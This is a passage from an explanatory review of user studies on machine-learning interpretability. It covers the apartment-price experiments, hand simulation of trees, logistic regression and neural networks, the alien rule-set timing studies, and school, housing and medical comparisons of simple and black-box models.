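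Even with the warning, people probably corrected too little. They valued the larger apartment at $1.27 million, more than any real one-bedroom apartment in the experiments sold for. The four real one-bedroom apartments of about 550 square feet or less sold for $525,000 to $824,000, yet the warned groups' estimates for a 350-square-foot one averaged $840,000 and $890,000.

### How well this supports overload

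Anchoring on a simulated price can't be the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment nobody simulated the model and people who saw the weights were still worse at correcting it. Anchoring may have made the problem worse in the first two experiments. Everyone also had the model's own prediction on the screen throughout.

The evidence for overload is weaker. If people who saw the weights had failed to notice the bathrooms, a warning about the bathrooms should have helped them more than it helped the others. For the larger apartment, it lowered their average estimate by $160,000, compared with $50,000 in the black-box group. For the smaller one, the reductions were $140,000 and $80,000. A rough calculation from the published averages and tests suggests that the warning really did shrink the gap between the groups on the larger apartment, by about 2.6 standard errors, but the change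 of about 1.4 standard errors on the smaller one could easily be chance. So the evidence that the warning removed the disadvantage of visible weights comes mostly from one invented apartment.

The experiment also didn't measure attention. The warning described what was odd and included a request to act on it, so it could have worked on people who had noticed the bathrooms but hadn't thought they should overrule the model. One rival explanation is that a visible formula makes a price look justified. Someone who sees that three bathrooms account for $1,050,000 of the total may accept the high price for that reason. People using a black box don't see a reason for the price, so they have more room to doubt it. On this view, too, a warning would help people who saw the formula more than those who didn't, because it gives them a reason to question the sum.

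Overload is also a slightly odd explanation here, since the glass-box screen in this experiment added only two weights and a constant to the eight facts that everyone saw. Those three numbers could still have distracted people, for instance if they spent their time checking the arithmetic. But the problem would then be distraction more than the amount of information, and hiding six of eight weights would not solve it.

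Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say the results are consistent with their explanation, but acknowledge that they collected no data on how people reasoned. They suggest interviewing people or asking them to think aloud as they work. Even asking people at the end how many bathrooms the last apartment had would have helped. If those who saw the weights remembered the three bathrooms as well as everyone else, overload would be a poor explanation.

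The strange apartments also all involved the same flaw. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom looks reasonable on its own for New York, and it causes trouble only for apartments with a rare combination of features. By contrast, a doctor can recognize the fault in the pneumonia model that Lipton describes just by seeing that it treats asthma as a sign of lower risk. Visible weights might well help people catch errors like that, and these experiments can't rule it out.

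### Advice for designers

The researchers drew three suggestions from these results. The first is to warn people when a case is unusual. The fourth experiment supports this, but its conditions were favorable because the researchers wrote the warning themselves, knew which apartments were odd and named the features responsible. In practice, they suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. None of the four experiments tested such a detector, which would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones. People who had seen many false alarms might start to ignore it.

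The second suggestion is to ask people for their own estimate before they see the prediction, or even the model. The third experiment did this and found no harm from visible weights, but it also changed several other things, so the result may not be due to asking first. The team also cites earlier research that found people remember and understand data better when they first predict it and then get feedback. But asking first takes time. People in the third experiment had to go through every apartment twice, which may be too slow for someone with hundreds of cases to decide.

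The third is to hide the weights until the user asks for them. This follows from the idea that clutter keeps people from noticing mistakes, but the team didn't test it. People who open the weights may be just as distracted as people who see them by default. They may also be most likely to open them when a prediction looks strange, and could then drop a correct suspicion because the formula seems to justify the price.

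### The researchers found the flaw by reading the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they found the bathroom problem themselves by looking at the weights, and they don't conclude that designers should prefer black boxes. They could easily see from the formula that another bathroom would add $350,000 even if nothing else about the apartment changed, and they used this to invent apartments that the model would overprice. A tester could have found the same flaw in a black box by entering the same apartment with one, two and three bathrooms, but only if they thought to try it. With more features, there would be many more combinations to try.

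They also note that policy makers may need to see inside a model that advises judges, to make sure it doesn't use race or a stand-in for race. As in the search for the bathroom problem, the policy makers would be checking the whole model and would know they were looking for faults. But the participants in the experiments saw one apartment at a time, earned a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, and weren't told to look for mistakes unless they were in a group that got the warning.

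## Working models by hand: decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks

All the apartment experiments used linear formulas, so they can't show whether a decision tree or a small neural network would be easier to follow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run decision trees, logistic regression models and neural networks by hand in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). A longer version of the paper by the same team (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) gives most of the details.

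Participants did two tasks with each model. In the first, forward simulation, they received a set of input values and worked out whether the model's output would be yes or no. In the second, the easier form of counterfactual simulation, the researchers changed one value slightly and asked what the new output would be. The researchers call a model "locally interpretable" if people can do both tasks. "Local" means that the tasks concern one case and small changes to it, not the whole model.

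Participants could see the full workings of every model. The decision trees appeared as flow charts, and the logistic regression and neural network models as worksheets with every weight printed on them. Since none of the models was a black box in the sense of having hidden workings, the study compares kinds of computation and doesn't test the effect of hiding the computation.

### Invented data

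The researchers invented the data so that nobody could draw on knowledge of a real subject. They generated 10,000 cases with two, four or eight features, all whole numbers and mostly between −200 and 200. They picked one feature and labelled a case "yes" if that feature was zero or more. Then they rotated the data, which mixed the features so that the label depended on all of them. A fourth dataset had two features and no rotation, because they thought it might produce especially easy models. All the trained models were at least 99% accurate on new cases.

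Rotation made the data harder to represent with a tree, because a slanted straight line then separates the yes cases from the no cases. Logistic regression can describe that line with one short formula, but a tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate the slant with a staircase of many small steps. The researchers did not limit the depth of the trees, and the one shown in the paper has paths at least ten tests long.

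### The worksheets

Logistic regression is a linear model with an extra step that converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. On the worksheet, participants wrote the product of each feature and its weight in a box, then added the products and a constant. They typed 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) into Google and answered yes if the result was 0.5 or more. The sample worksheet has five features, but none of the datasets described in the text has that number.

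The neural network had the same kind of worksheet for each unit, with a page for each layer. The text describes one hidden layer of three units, but the sample worksheet has two rounds of three. The sample's inputs are a = −85 and b = −17. The first unit computes −2.42 × −85 + 0 × −17 + 0.84 = 206.54. The second gives 16.42. The third gives −112.91, which becomes zero because these units replace negative totals with zero. The three results go into three more units, whose totals are all negative and so also become zero. That leaves only the final constant, −4.78, and the answer is no.

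Getting there takes 18 multiplications, though many of them are by zero. Logistic regression with two features takes two.

For the changed input, participants could see their earlier calculations for logistic regression and neural networks, but the worksheet didn't repeat the step-by-step instructions. With a decision tree, they could follow the flow chart from the start using the new values.

### Counting operations

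The team wanted a measure of difficulty that would work for any kind of model, so they proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. They rewrote the three models in plain Python and counted every arithmetic and true-or-false operation.

The paper's example runs two inputs through the same tree. With a = −80 and b = 200, the path to the answer has five tests and takes 17 operations. With a = −64 and b = 115, it has ten tests and takes 32. Each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. The end of the path takes two more, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations. For trees, the measure therefore depends only on the length of the path and not on the size of the whole tree, which Lipton had suggested as the basis of a separate kind of simulatability.

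Comparing different kinds of model this way is harder to justify, because the count gives checking whether −80 is below a threshold the same weight as multiplying −85 by −2.42. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* surveyed 334 people with multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas, and its results suggest that the kind of operation matters a lot. The researchers fitted a score out of 100 that combined accuracy with confidence. Each operation lowered the score by 0.5 points. Operations like sines, powers and roots each lowered it by another 3.4 points, and applying one of these directly to the result of another lowered it by 4.5 more.

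### Trees were easiest

Slack's team recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and paid them $3.50 each. The analysis covers the 930 who got a basic addition question right and said they had answered to the best of their ability. Some of the excluded participants had apparently worked hard but weren't confident in their answers.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
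| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would get about 50% right on each task and get both right about 25% of the time. The team balanced the cases so that half the correct answers were yes and the small change altered the answer in half the cases.

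Decision trees did better than both other models in every row (p < 10⁻⁸). Logistic regression did better than the neural network on changed inputs (p = 0.003) and on both tasks together (p = 0.0006). But Slack and colleagues did not show that logistic regression was easier to simulate than the neural network on the original input. They suggest this may be because the two worksheets were so similar.

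The team considered 28 tests, so it multiplied each of these p-values by 28, which is a strict correction. Without it, the p-value for logistic regression against the network on the original input would be about 0.046. So the study is weak evidence of a small difference and not evidence that the two are equally easy. The tests also treated each model's results as if they came from different people, although everyone worked with all three models. Comparing each person's own answers across the models might have given a clearer result.

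The scores for logistic regression look low for a model that many researchers consider interpretable. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, 64% correct would mean that only 27% knew the answer, compared with 54% for trees and 20% for the network. On changed inputs, the figures would be 25% for logistic regression, 55% for trees and 7% for the network. These estimates are rough, since someone who makes a small arithmetic mistake may still get the right yes-or-no answer.

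For logistic regression, the changed input should have been easier than the original. Only one feature had changed, so people could multiply the change by that feature's weight and add the result to their old total. For example, if the total was 30 and a feature with a weight of −0.5 rose by 10, the new total would be 25. Yet people did no better than on the original input. Some may not have seen the shortcut, and others started from a wrong total. Of the people who got the first answer right, 72% also got the second right, compared with 46% of those who got the first wrong.

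A neural network generally has no such shortcut, because changing one feature can affect every unit. Even among people who simulated the network correctly the first time, only 61% were right about the changed input.

Part of the trees' lead may come from the unrotated dataset, where a tree only has to test whether one feature is negative, while logistic regression still requires the full worksheet. If a quarter of participants got this tree and all of them answered correctly, the success rate for the other trees would be about 69% on the original input, much closer to the 64% for logistic regression. The team also warns that its results apply to the models as it displayed them. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) review later comparisons of trees with weights and find that neither is always better.

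### Accuracy fell with operation count only for trees

Before the study, the team registered two predictions, that people would take longer and be less accurate when a model required more operations. The prediction about time held up well for both the original input and the changed one, though the pattern for changed inputs was clearest with trees.

Only decision trees showed a clear fall in accuracy as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks, although their abstract doesn't limit the decline to trees. One reason may be that the operation counts for these two models covered a narrower range. These counts depend on the number of features, not on the particular input, so there were only a few to compare. They also didn't overlap between the two models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more operations from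 the effect of model type.

The study supports using operation count to compare short and long paths through a tree, but gives much less support for using it to compare a tree with a network. The network required many more multiplications than logistic regression, yet accuracy on the original input was only four percentage points lower, possibly because the worksheet broke the multiplications into small steps.

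Researchers have since used similar counts in place of experiments with people. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared models that control simulated robots and video games. They rewrote each model as a step-by-step program and measured the program's running time and size. Trees rated as more interpretable than neural networks on running time, but some networks rated better on program size, so which model looks easier can depend on the measure.

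*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) counts the conditions that a program playing the video game Seaquest checks before each decision. The new system checks about 3, compared with nearly 24 for an earlier one, and the paper describes the new system's rules as well within the limits of human working memory. But the count covers only the rules that choose which skill to use, not the neural networks that carry out the skills, which are harder to work through by hand.

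### Calculating an answer and understanding a model

Slack's team calls its definition of interpretability deliberately narrow and defends it as a basic requirement. The longer version of the paper gives the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score. If the attorney can run the model, they and their client can see what went into the score and check the calculation. If they can also work out how changing an input affects the result, they can check whether the client would have received a different score with another race or sex, which could help them challenge the score in court.

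An article in the AI Incident Database describes a similar real case. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was denied parole because of a high COMPAS score, despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the inputs, but the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the error mattered.

These cases support publishing models more than simplifying them. If a model were public, an attorney could check its score with a spreadsheet, whether it was a tree or a network, and would probably make fewer mistakes than people filling in boxes by hand. A simple model might still be easier to explain to a parole board, but the study didn't ask anyone to explain a model.

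People can also get the right answer by following the worksheet without understanding much. In the last step for logistic regression, for example, participants typed a formula into Google that gives 0.5 or more exactly when the total is zero or more, so anyone who understood it could have skipped the step and looked at the sign of the total. In the sample worksheet for the neural network, the changed input lowers *a* from −85 to −89. Two of the units in the second round had totals of −221 and −85, much too low for such a small change to bring them above zero. The other has only zero weights, so its inputs make no difference. Someone who saw this would know without recalculating anything that the answer is still no.

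The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, draws on two accounts of what it takes to grasp a model. In the first, a person can reason about the model and work out what would happen if things were different. In the second, a person can anticipate the model's general behaviour without calculating. The changed-input task comes fairly close to testing the first, although with a tree people could simply follow the chart again. The study doesn't test the second. Someone who knows that extra bathrooms raise an apartment's predicted price has this second kind of understanding even if they often get the sum wrong, so accurate calculation may not be a minimum requirement for understanding a model.

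The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* proposes a harder test. A person studies a model for a few hours, gives back the description, and then has to run the model with only a pen and blank paper. Memorizing a large table of weights would be impractical, so the person would need to know how the model makes its decisions. Slack's participants had the weights and instructions in front of them throughout. The people in the apartment study who seem to have learned the two-feature formula's weights came closer to passing.

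People may do much worse when they have to learn a model from examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit text and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards, they predicted its output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help, even for a linear model that gives each word a weight. The linear model has far more features than the models in Slack's study, and the participants had no worksheet to work through.

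## Rule sets of different lengths: what slows readers down

A decision tree may be easier to work through than a neural network because it is smaller or because it uses a different kind of calculation, and comparing the two can't separate these causes. Lage and colleagues studied only rule sets and varied their complexity. They wanted to help people who write software that learns rule sets from data. Such software often penalises complexity, which keeps the model small but can make it less accurate, so it is useful to know which kinds of complexity are most worth penalising.

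### Feeding an alien

The rules describe what imaginary aliens like to eat. Lage and colleagues chose aliens because nobody has prior knowledge of their tastes. They also told participants that every question was about a different alien, so there was no point in remembering earlier answers. One of their examples has two rules, which in full sentences would be:

- If the alien is calm, or it is nodding and the weather is sunny, serve spices, or serve vegetables together with grains.
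- If the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or the alien is calm, serve dairy or vegetables.

Suppose that an alien is nodding and grumpy and that the weather is sunny. The first rule applies and the second doesn't. Participants did three tasks with rules like these:

- In simulation, they chose food groups that would satisfy the alien. Here they could tick spices, or vegetables and grains.
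- In verification, they judged a suggested meal. The alien would like cinnamon and rice, because cinnamon is a spice.
- In the counterfactual task, one fact changed, and they said whether this affected the alien's satisfaction with the meal. If the weather turns rainy, the second rule applies instead. Cinnamon and rice include no dairy or vegetables, so the alien is no longer satisfied.

The screen listed the foods in each group, such as bagels, rice and pasta for grains. It also showed conditions in blue and outcomes in orange, because pilot studies had found that this made the rules easier to read. Writing the rules as paragraphs seemed to make them harder to read.

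Other participants chose drugs for an alien's symptoms. The medical rules had the same logical structure as the recipe rules but different wording. Lage and colleagues wanted to see whether people would behave differently when a mistake could be fatal rather than just unpleasant.

### Three kinds of complexity

The team ran three experiments in each domain. One varied the number of lines in the rule set (two, five or ten) and the number of terms in each outcome (two or five). The team lengthened the outcomes rather than the conditions because readers can scan the conditions for words that describe the alien, but have to read the whole outcome.

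Another experiment varied the number of new concepts, which the team calls cognitive chunks. In an example from the group's earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a line at the top of the rule set defines "windy" to mean that the alien is checking the news or coughing, and a later rule uses the word. The rule set can instead omit the definition and spell out "checking the news or coughing" wherever "windy" would have appeared. In the 2019 experiment, the rule sets contained one, three or five such concepts, either named or spelled out.

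The last experiment varied how many times the facts about the alien appeared in the rules, from two to five. More repetition gives readers more places to check before they find the rule that applies.

### More than half the participants dropped out of the analysis

The team recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of the six experiments, and paid them $3 for about 19 minutes of work. Everyone got a tutorial and three practice questions, one for each task, and those who made a mistake got three more. The analysis includes only people who got all three questions right in the first or second set, and excludes six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. This left 367 people, or 41% of those recruited.

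Lage and colleagues thought that many of the people they excluded were rushing to get paid. In a second report on the same experiments, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), they add that the tasks were probably hard for lay people, because they had designed them for expert users. If so, the exclusions are evidence that many people struggle with rule sets, even after a tutorial.

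The selection makes the accuracy figures higher than they would be for lay people in general, because everyone in the analysis had already shown they could do the tasks. It also means the figures aren't comparable with those from Slack's study, which kept 930 of its 1,000 participants. The selection distorts comparisons between rule sets less, because each participant saw every version in their experiment. But the study can't measure whether someone who struggles with two rules would be unable to follow ten.

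### New concepts cost the most time

These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rule set | Medicine | Recipes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
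| One more repetition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

The team corrected for the large number of tests, so a p-value has to be below about 0.0008 to count as significant. By that standard, both effects involving concepts are significant in both domains, and repetition has no significant effect in either. The effects of lines and outcome terms are significant only in medicine. (The text of Lage and colleagues names recipes instead, but the p-values they list show that this is a slip.)

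Over the full range the team tested, four extra concepts added about 24 seconds, eight extra lines added 8 to 9 seconds, and three extra outcome terms added 5 to 7 seconds.

One reason for the difference is probably that the team designed the questions so that people needed every concept to reach the answer. But each fact about the alien appeared three times no matter how many lines there were, so a longer rule set mostly added lines that people could glance at and ignore.

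Decision trees show a similar pattern. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people, including students and data-mining experts, to use trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. How far down the tree people had to read mattered more than how many leaves (end points) it had. When people classified an animal, a deeper answer took significantly longer to find in 13 of 18 comparisons, while extra leaves slowed people down only when the question wasn't trivial.

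### The ranking is less certain than it looks

Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts matter most, length comes second, and repetition matters relatively little. They suggest that researchers worry less about overlap between rules, which some existing software penalises, and more about length and new concepts.

The earlier study gives some reason to doubt this ranking. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people, kept 452 and tested only verification. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later study. Going from two lines to ten therefore added 26 to 30 seconds, roughly as much as four extra concepts did. It isn't clear why extra lines slowed readers more in the earlier study. The later estimate averages over three tasks, and the two studies also used different rule sets.

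The earlier study also found that each repetition added a significant 2.4 seconds for recipes, and 2.1 seconds for medicine, which was not significant after correction. The later results are consistent with this. A rough calculation from the published p-value for medicine suggests that the true effect could be between zero and about 5 seconds per repetition. It would be safer to say that repetition probably slows readers a little than that it has no effect.

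Another problem is that the team wrote only one rule set by hand for each combination of settings, and shuffled the words between tasks. The results on length therefore come from six logical structures. If the ten-line rule sets were awkward for some other reason, that would show up as an effect of length. Testing two domains doesn't help much, because both used the same structures. The agreement between the domains does suggest that people read the rules in much the same way whether the subject was dinner or medicine.

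### Naming a concept made people slower

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rule set spelled out a phrase than when it used a short name like "windy" instead. The team had expected the names to help because they are shorter. In the earlier study, people were also faster with the full phrases, by 12 to 15 seconds, so the result is probably not due to chance.

The named versions take longer partly because each definition adds a line. In the later study, they had three extra lines on average, which at about a second each would explain only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. The rest may come from jumping between two places. Someone who sees that the alien is coughing has to find the definition, remember that coughing means "windy", then search for "windy" in the other rules. When the phrase is spelled out, they can look for "coughing" and answer the question from one line. Lage and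 colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant words might remove the disadvantage.

These concepts also differ from Miller's chunks, which people had already learned. Participants read an arbitrary definition, used it for one question, then moved on to another alien. Learning a term like "windy" was extra work and saved them little reading, because each named concept appeared only twice in the rules.

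A doctor who reads "kidney failure" in a rule already knows what it means, and might be much slower if the rule instead listed the test results that define it. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. They recommend testing concepts that are more familiar or that appear more often. Until someone does, their result is a good reason to avoid inventing names for a reader who will see a model once, but it gives little reason to avoid established terms.

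### Accuracy hardly changed

None of the variations significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people spent longer on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. Their pilot studies support this explanation. When people had to answer quickly, they were much less accurate because they guessed rather than let the time run out. Someone who has to get through a long queue of cases might therefore make more mistakes with rules that slowed these participants by only a few seconds.

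The instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because people had the same instructions for counterfactual questions and still got more of them wrong. The gap was largest in the experiments on length. The estimates there imply that someone who got 95% of simulation questions right would get only about 80% of counterfactual questions right, and guessing would get half right. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, which makes sense because people had to work through the rules twice, once for the original facts and once for the changed ones, and then compare the results.

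Piltaver's team found something similar with decision trees. People classified 98% of animals correctly, but answered only 88% correctly when asked which of an animal's properties would have to change to put it in a different class. Students got 83% of these questions right, and data-mining experts got 96%.

The exclusions may also have hidden some effects of complexity, because people who passed the practice test may have found even the longer rules manageable. Longer rules may still cause some mistakes. In both domains, people were less accurate when the outcomes had more terms, though neither result was significant after correction (uncorrected p = 0.01 and p = 0.08). In the earlier study, accuracy fell slightly as lines were added to the medical rules (p = 0.0001), but rose slightly as concepts were added (p = 0.0004). Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make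 people slow down and think more carefully.

Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times. People found rule sets harder to use when the rules had more lines, longer outcomes or more concepts. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to use ratings as a cheaper measure. They also warn that participants may have disliked the slow questions because people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

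### Counting features or lines is not enough

The two versions of the "windy" rules use the same features and give the same answer for every alien. They are equally simple by number of features, yet people take much longer to use one of them. The slower version has more lines, but the difference in time is larger than we would predict from the line counts, at least in the later study. Neither count reflects whether readers need a line to reach the answer, or whether they already know the concepts in it.

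There may be no single count that works everywhere. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, by Isaac Lage and colleagues, describes a way to involve people in choosing a model, so that researchers don't have to settle on a measure such as sparsity in advance. The measures that best matched people's performance seemed to differ between datasets.

Layout can matter too. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four formats: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a formula. A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions and gives an outcome for each. The invented loan tree from the start would look like this:

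| | Income up to $30,000 | Income of $30,001–$60,000 | Income above $60,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt up to $25,000 | Refuse | Lend | Lend |
| Debt above $25,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Lend |

People who used tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than those who used the other formats, and they found tables easiest to use. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements about a model and judged whether two models were equivalent.

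A table lets people go straight to the cell they need, but it can grow quickly. With ten yes-or-no features, a full table would need 1,024 cells, even if a few short rules could express the same model. Preferences may also depend on the task. Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people using the formats in games preferred trees to tables.

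## School and housing decisions: black boxes understood as well as simple models

Finding the most readable layout is of little use if readable models predict badly. On data whose features have natural meanings, however, logistic regression and short rule lists often predict about as well as neural networks and large collections of trees. Many researchers believe that the best predictions require a model nobody can follow. Rudin, who wants glass-box models wherever the stakes are high, calls this a myth, at least for such data.

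Rudin criticizes a chart published by DARPA, a US military research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. But when Rudin worked with a team to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct problems in the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

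Rudin also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest just as well. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Both sides of this dispute assume that people understand decision trees and linear formulas better than black boxes. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption on people who work in schools and real estate.

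### Three models, four displays

The education task used records of 1,044 Portuguese students. Its model predicted who would fail the final year of high school, so that a school could offer tutoring to the quarter most at risk. The housing task used 21,613 sales in King County, Washington. Its model predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which quarter to inspect.

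For each task, Bell and colleagues chose a decision tree, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines the answers of many trees. The forest, which is too complex to follow, was the black box, and participants saw none of its trees. The study's "two black-box models" were the same forest, shown with SHAP explanations in half of the black-box conditions and without them in the other half.

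Everyone saw a description of the model and a list of features, with darker shading for those that mattered more to the model overall. The rest of the screen depended on the group:

- The tree group saw the tree diagram.
- The linear regression group saw the formula and the cut-off score.
- The SHAP group saw a SHAP chart for the case in question.
- The plain black-box group saw nothing more.

The team recruited 168 people for each task through Prolific. Each person used one simple model and one black box, in random order. The analysis includes 160 observations for the simple models and 160 for the black boxes in each domain, with 69 to 91 for each display.

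People answered two questions about each model. The first was a forward simulation, in which they saw a student or house and predicted which of two answers the model would give. For the second, they saw a case and the model's output, and picked which of five features was most important in the model overall.

### The averages hide large differences between displays

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the simple models and the black boxes in how well people could anticipate the output (p = 0.296 in both domains) or name the most important feature (p = 0.087 in education and 0.108 in housing).

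The displays differed much more than these averages suggest. The table gives the share of people who named what appears to have been the correct feature, and the share of education participants who rated the system confusing (at least 4 out of 5).

| Display | Named first-year grade (education) | Named house grade (housing) | Confused (education) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) | 22 of 83 (27%) |
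| Linear regression | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) | 41 of 77 (53%) |
| Black box, no SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) | 14 of 69 (20%) |
| Black box with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) | 35 of 91 (38%) |

The paper shows the scores for anticipating the output only in a chart, but it reports tests comparing each display with the tree. In housing, people with the plain black box (p < 0.001) or linear regression (p = 0.002) did significantly worse than people with the tree. People with SHAP did slightly better than those with the tree, but not significantly (p = 0.09). The black boxes matched the simple models on average because people did well with one black-box display and badly with the other. In education, people did best with the plain black box, but no display differed significantly from the tree.

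People found the simple models more confusing than the black boxes in both domains (p = 0.004 in education and p < 0.001 in housing), and in housing they also felt they understood the simple models less well (p = 0.014). These results don't support the paper's claim that its finding of no difference also holds for how well people felt they understood the models.

### Two proposed reasons

The first reason Bell and colleagues give is that extra information confused people, much like the information overload proposed in the apartment study. Just over half of the education participants who saw a linear formula found the system confusing, compared with a fifth of those who saw the plain black box. Participants were randomly assigned to the displays, so the displays probably caused most of this difference.

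It is less clear that confusion caused mistakes. Confused participants were worse at anticipating the model's output, except with the plain black box, where they still did well, though there were only 14 of them. But people who find such tasks hard would probably report more confusion and make more mistakes whatever was on the screen. Extra information seemed to help people who weren't confused.

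The second reason is that the tree diagram misled people about which feature mattered most. In housing, 30 of the 76 people given a tree named the size of the living area, 24 named the size of the house above ground, and only 20 named house grade. Bell and colleagues conclude that people tended to pick the feature at the root, where the tree begins, or one at the end of a branch.

This mistake is easy to make because the root holds the first test, but a feature's importance depends on all the tests that use it. In the invented loan tree, debt is at the root, but income determines the answer in both branches. The diagram did much less harm in education, where 78% of people shown a tree still named first-year grade. The housing question may have been harder because three of the five options were measures of living space.

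### How far the result supports equality

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that 33 of the 160 people anticipated only one of their two models correctly, with 20 correct on one kind of model and 13 on the other. That is a gap of about 4 percentage points, and the true gap could be as large as 11. The paper also prints identical test results for both domains, which is unlikely with different people and models, so one set may be a copying error.

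People may even have done better with the black boxes on the housing feature question. If house grade was the right answer for every model, 120 of 160 people were right about the black box and 91 of 160 about the simple model. A gap that large gives a p-value below 0.01 however the individual answers are paired, but the paper reports 0.108.

But naming one feature is much easier than simulating a model. The shading already showed everyone which feature mattered most, so a person could answer correctly by finding the darkest row, without knowing whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction. The linear formula and the SHAP chart mostly pointed to the same feature, which may be why people did well with them. Some people also misread the question and named the feature that mattered most for the student or house on the screen. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and say the scores are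 probably too low.

Anticipating the output is a better test of understanding, but each person answered only one such question per model, and random guesses would be right half the time. People could also rely on what they already knew. A teacher may expect a student with poor first-year grades to fail, and a reasonably accurate model will usually predict the same, so the teacher can anticipate the output without understanding the model. Bell and colleagues wanted people to use their expertise, and removed zip codes from the housing data partly for that reason. Lage and colleagues had invented aliens to rule out such knowledge. A stricter test would include cases where the model departs from common sense, like the apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

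Bell and colleagues compare a black box to a television, which people can use without knowing how it produces a picture. This kind of understanding may be enough for someone who only needs to anticipate ordinary outputs, but it is less helpful to an auditor looking for a fault. The researchers don't recommend black boxes for every purpose.

### Medical students rated trees highest

*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) also questioned the usual ranking, in which linear regression is the easiest model to understand and the least accurate, and deep neural networks are the hardest to understand and the most accurate. The researchers asked 201 medical students to rate how well five kinds of model explained their predictions. About half saw models for predicting heart disease from 13 facts about each patient, and the others saw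 models for detecting tumours in brain scans.

| Model | Median rating out of 7, heart | Median rating out of 7, brain | Accuracy, heart | Accuracy, brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 | 74% | 58% |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 | 78% | 66% |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 | 63% | 44% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 | 82% | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 2 | 84% | 89% |

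The ratings fell into three groups instead of declining steadily as accuracy rose. Students rated the tree-based models highest and the neural network lowest. In between, they rated linear regression about the same as the support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary that can be curved.

These ratings measure how students felt about a picture. Herm and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict a model's output. For example, students rated the random forest highly even though they didn't see all of its 100 trees. The neural network's low rating is unsurprising, since it came with no explanation.

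The accuracy figures are not a fair measure of simple models either. Because 55% of the brain scans showed no tumour, always answering "no tumour" would have been more accurate than linear regression, which was right 44% of the time. On the heart data, linear regression was significantly less accurate than every other model, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another.

In both studies, users found linear formulas less clear than researchers tend to assume. The results for black boxes differ, probably because participants answered different questions. A student asked to rate an explanation will give a lower rating to a model that has none, while a teacher asked whether a system is confusing may prefer one that shows less.

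### How much accuracy a readable model costs

In the school and housing tasks, the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best simple model 88%. The gap was larger when Bell and colleagues looked only at the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, since assessors would inspect those. The best black box, XGBoost, was correct for about 85% of these houses, and the best simple model for about 78%. But participants never saw XGBoost. They saw a forest, which also combines many trees and scored 78%, the same as the tree.

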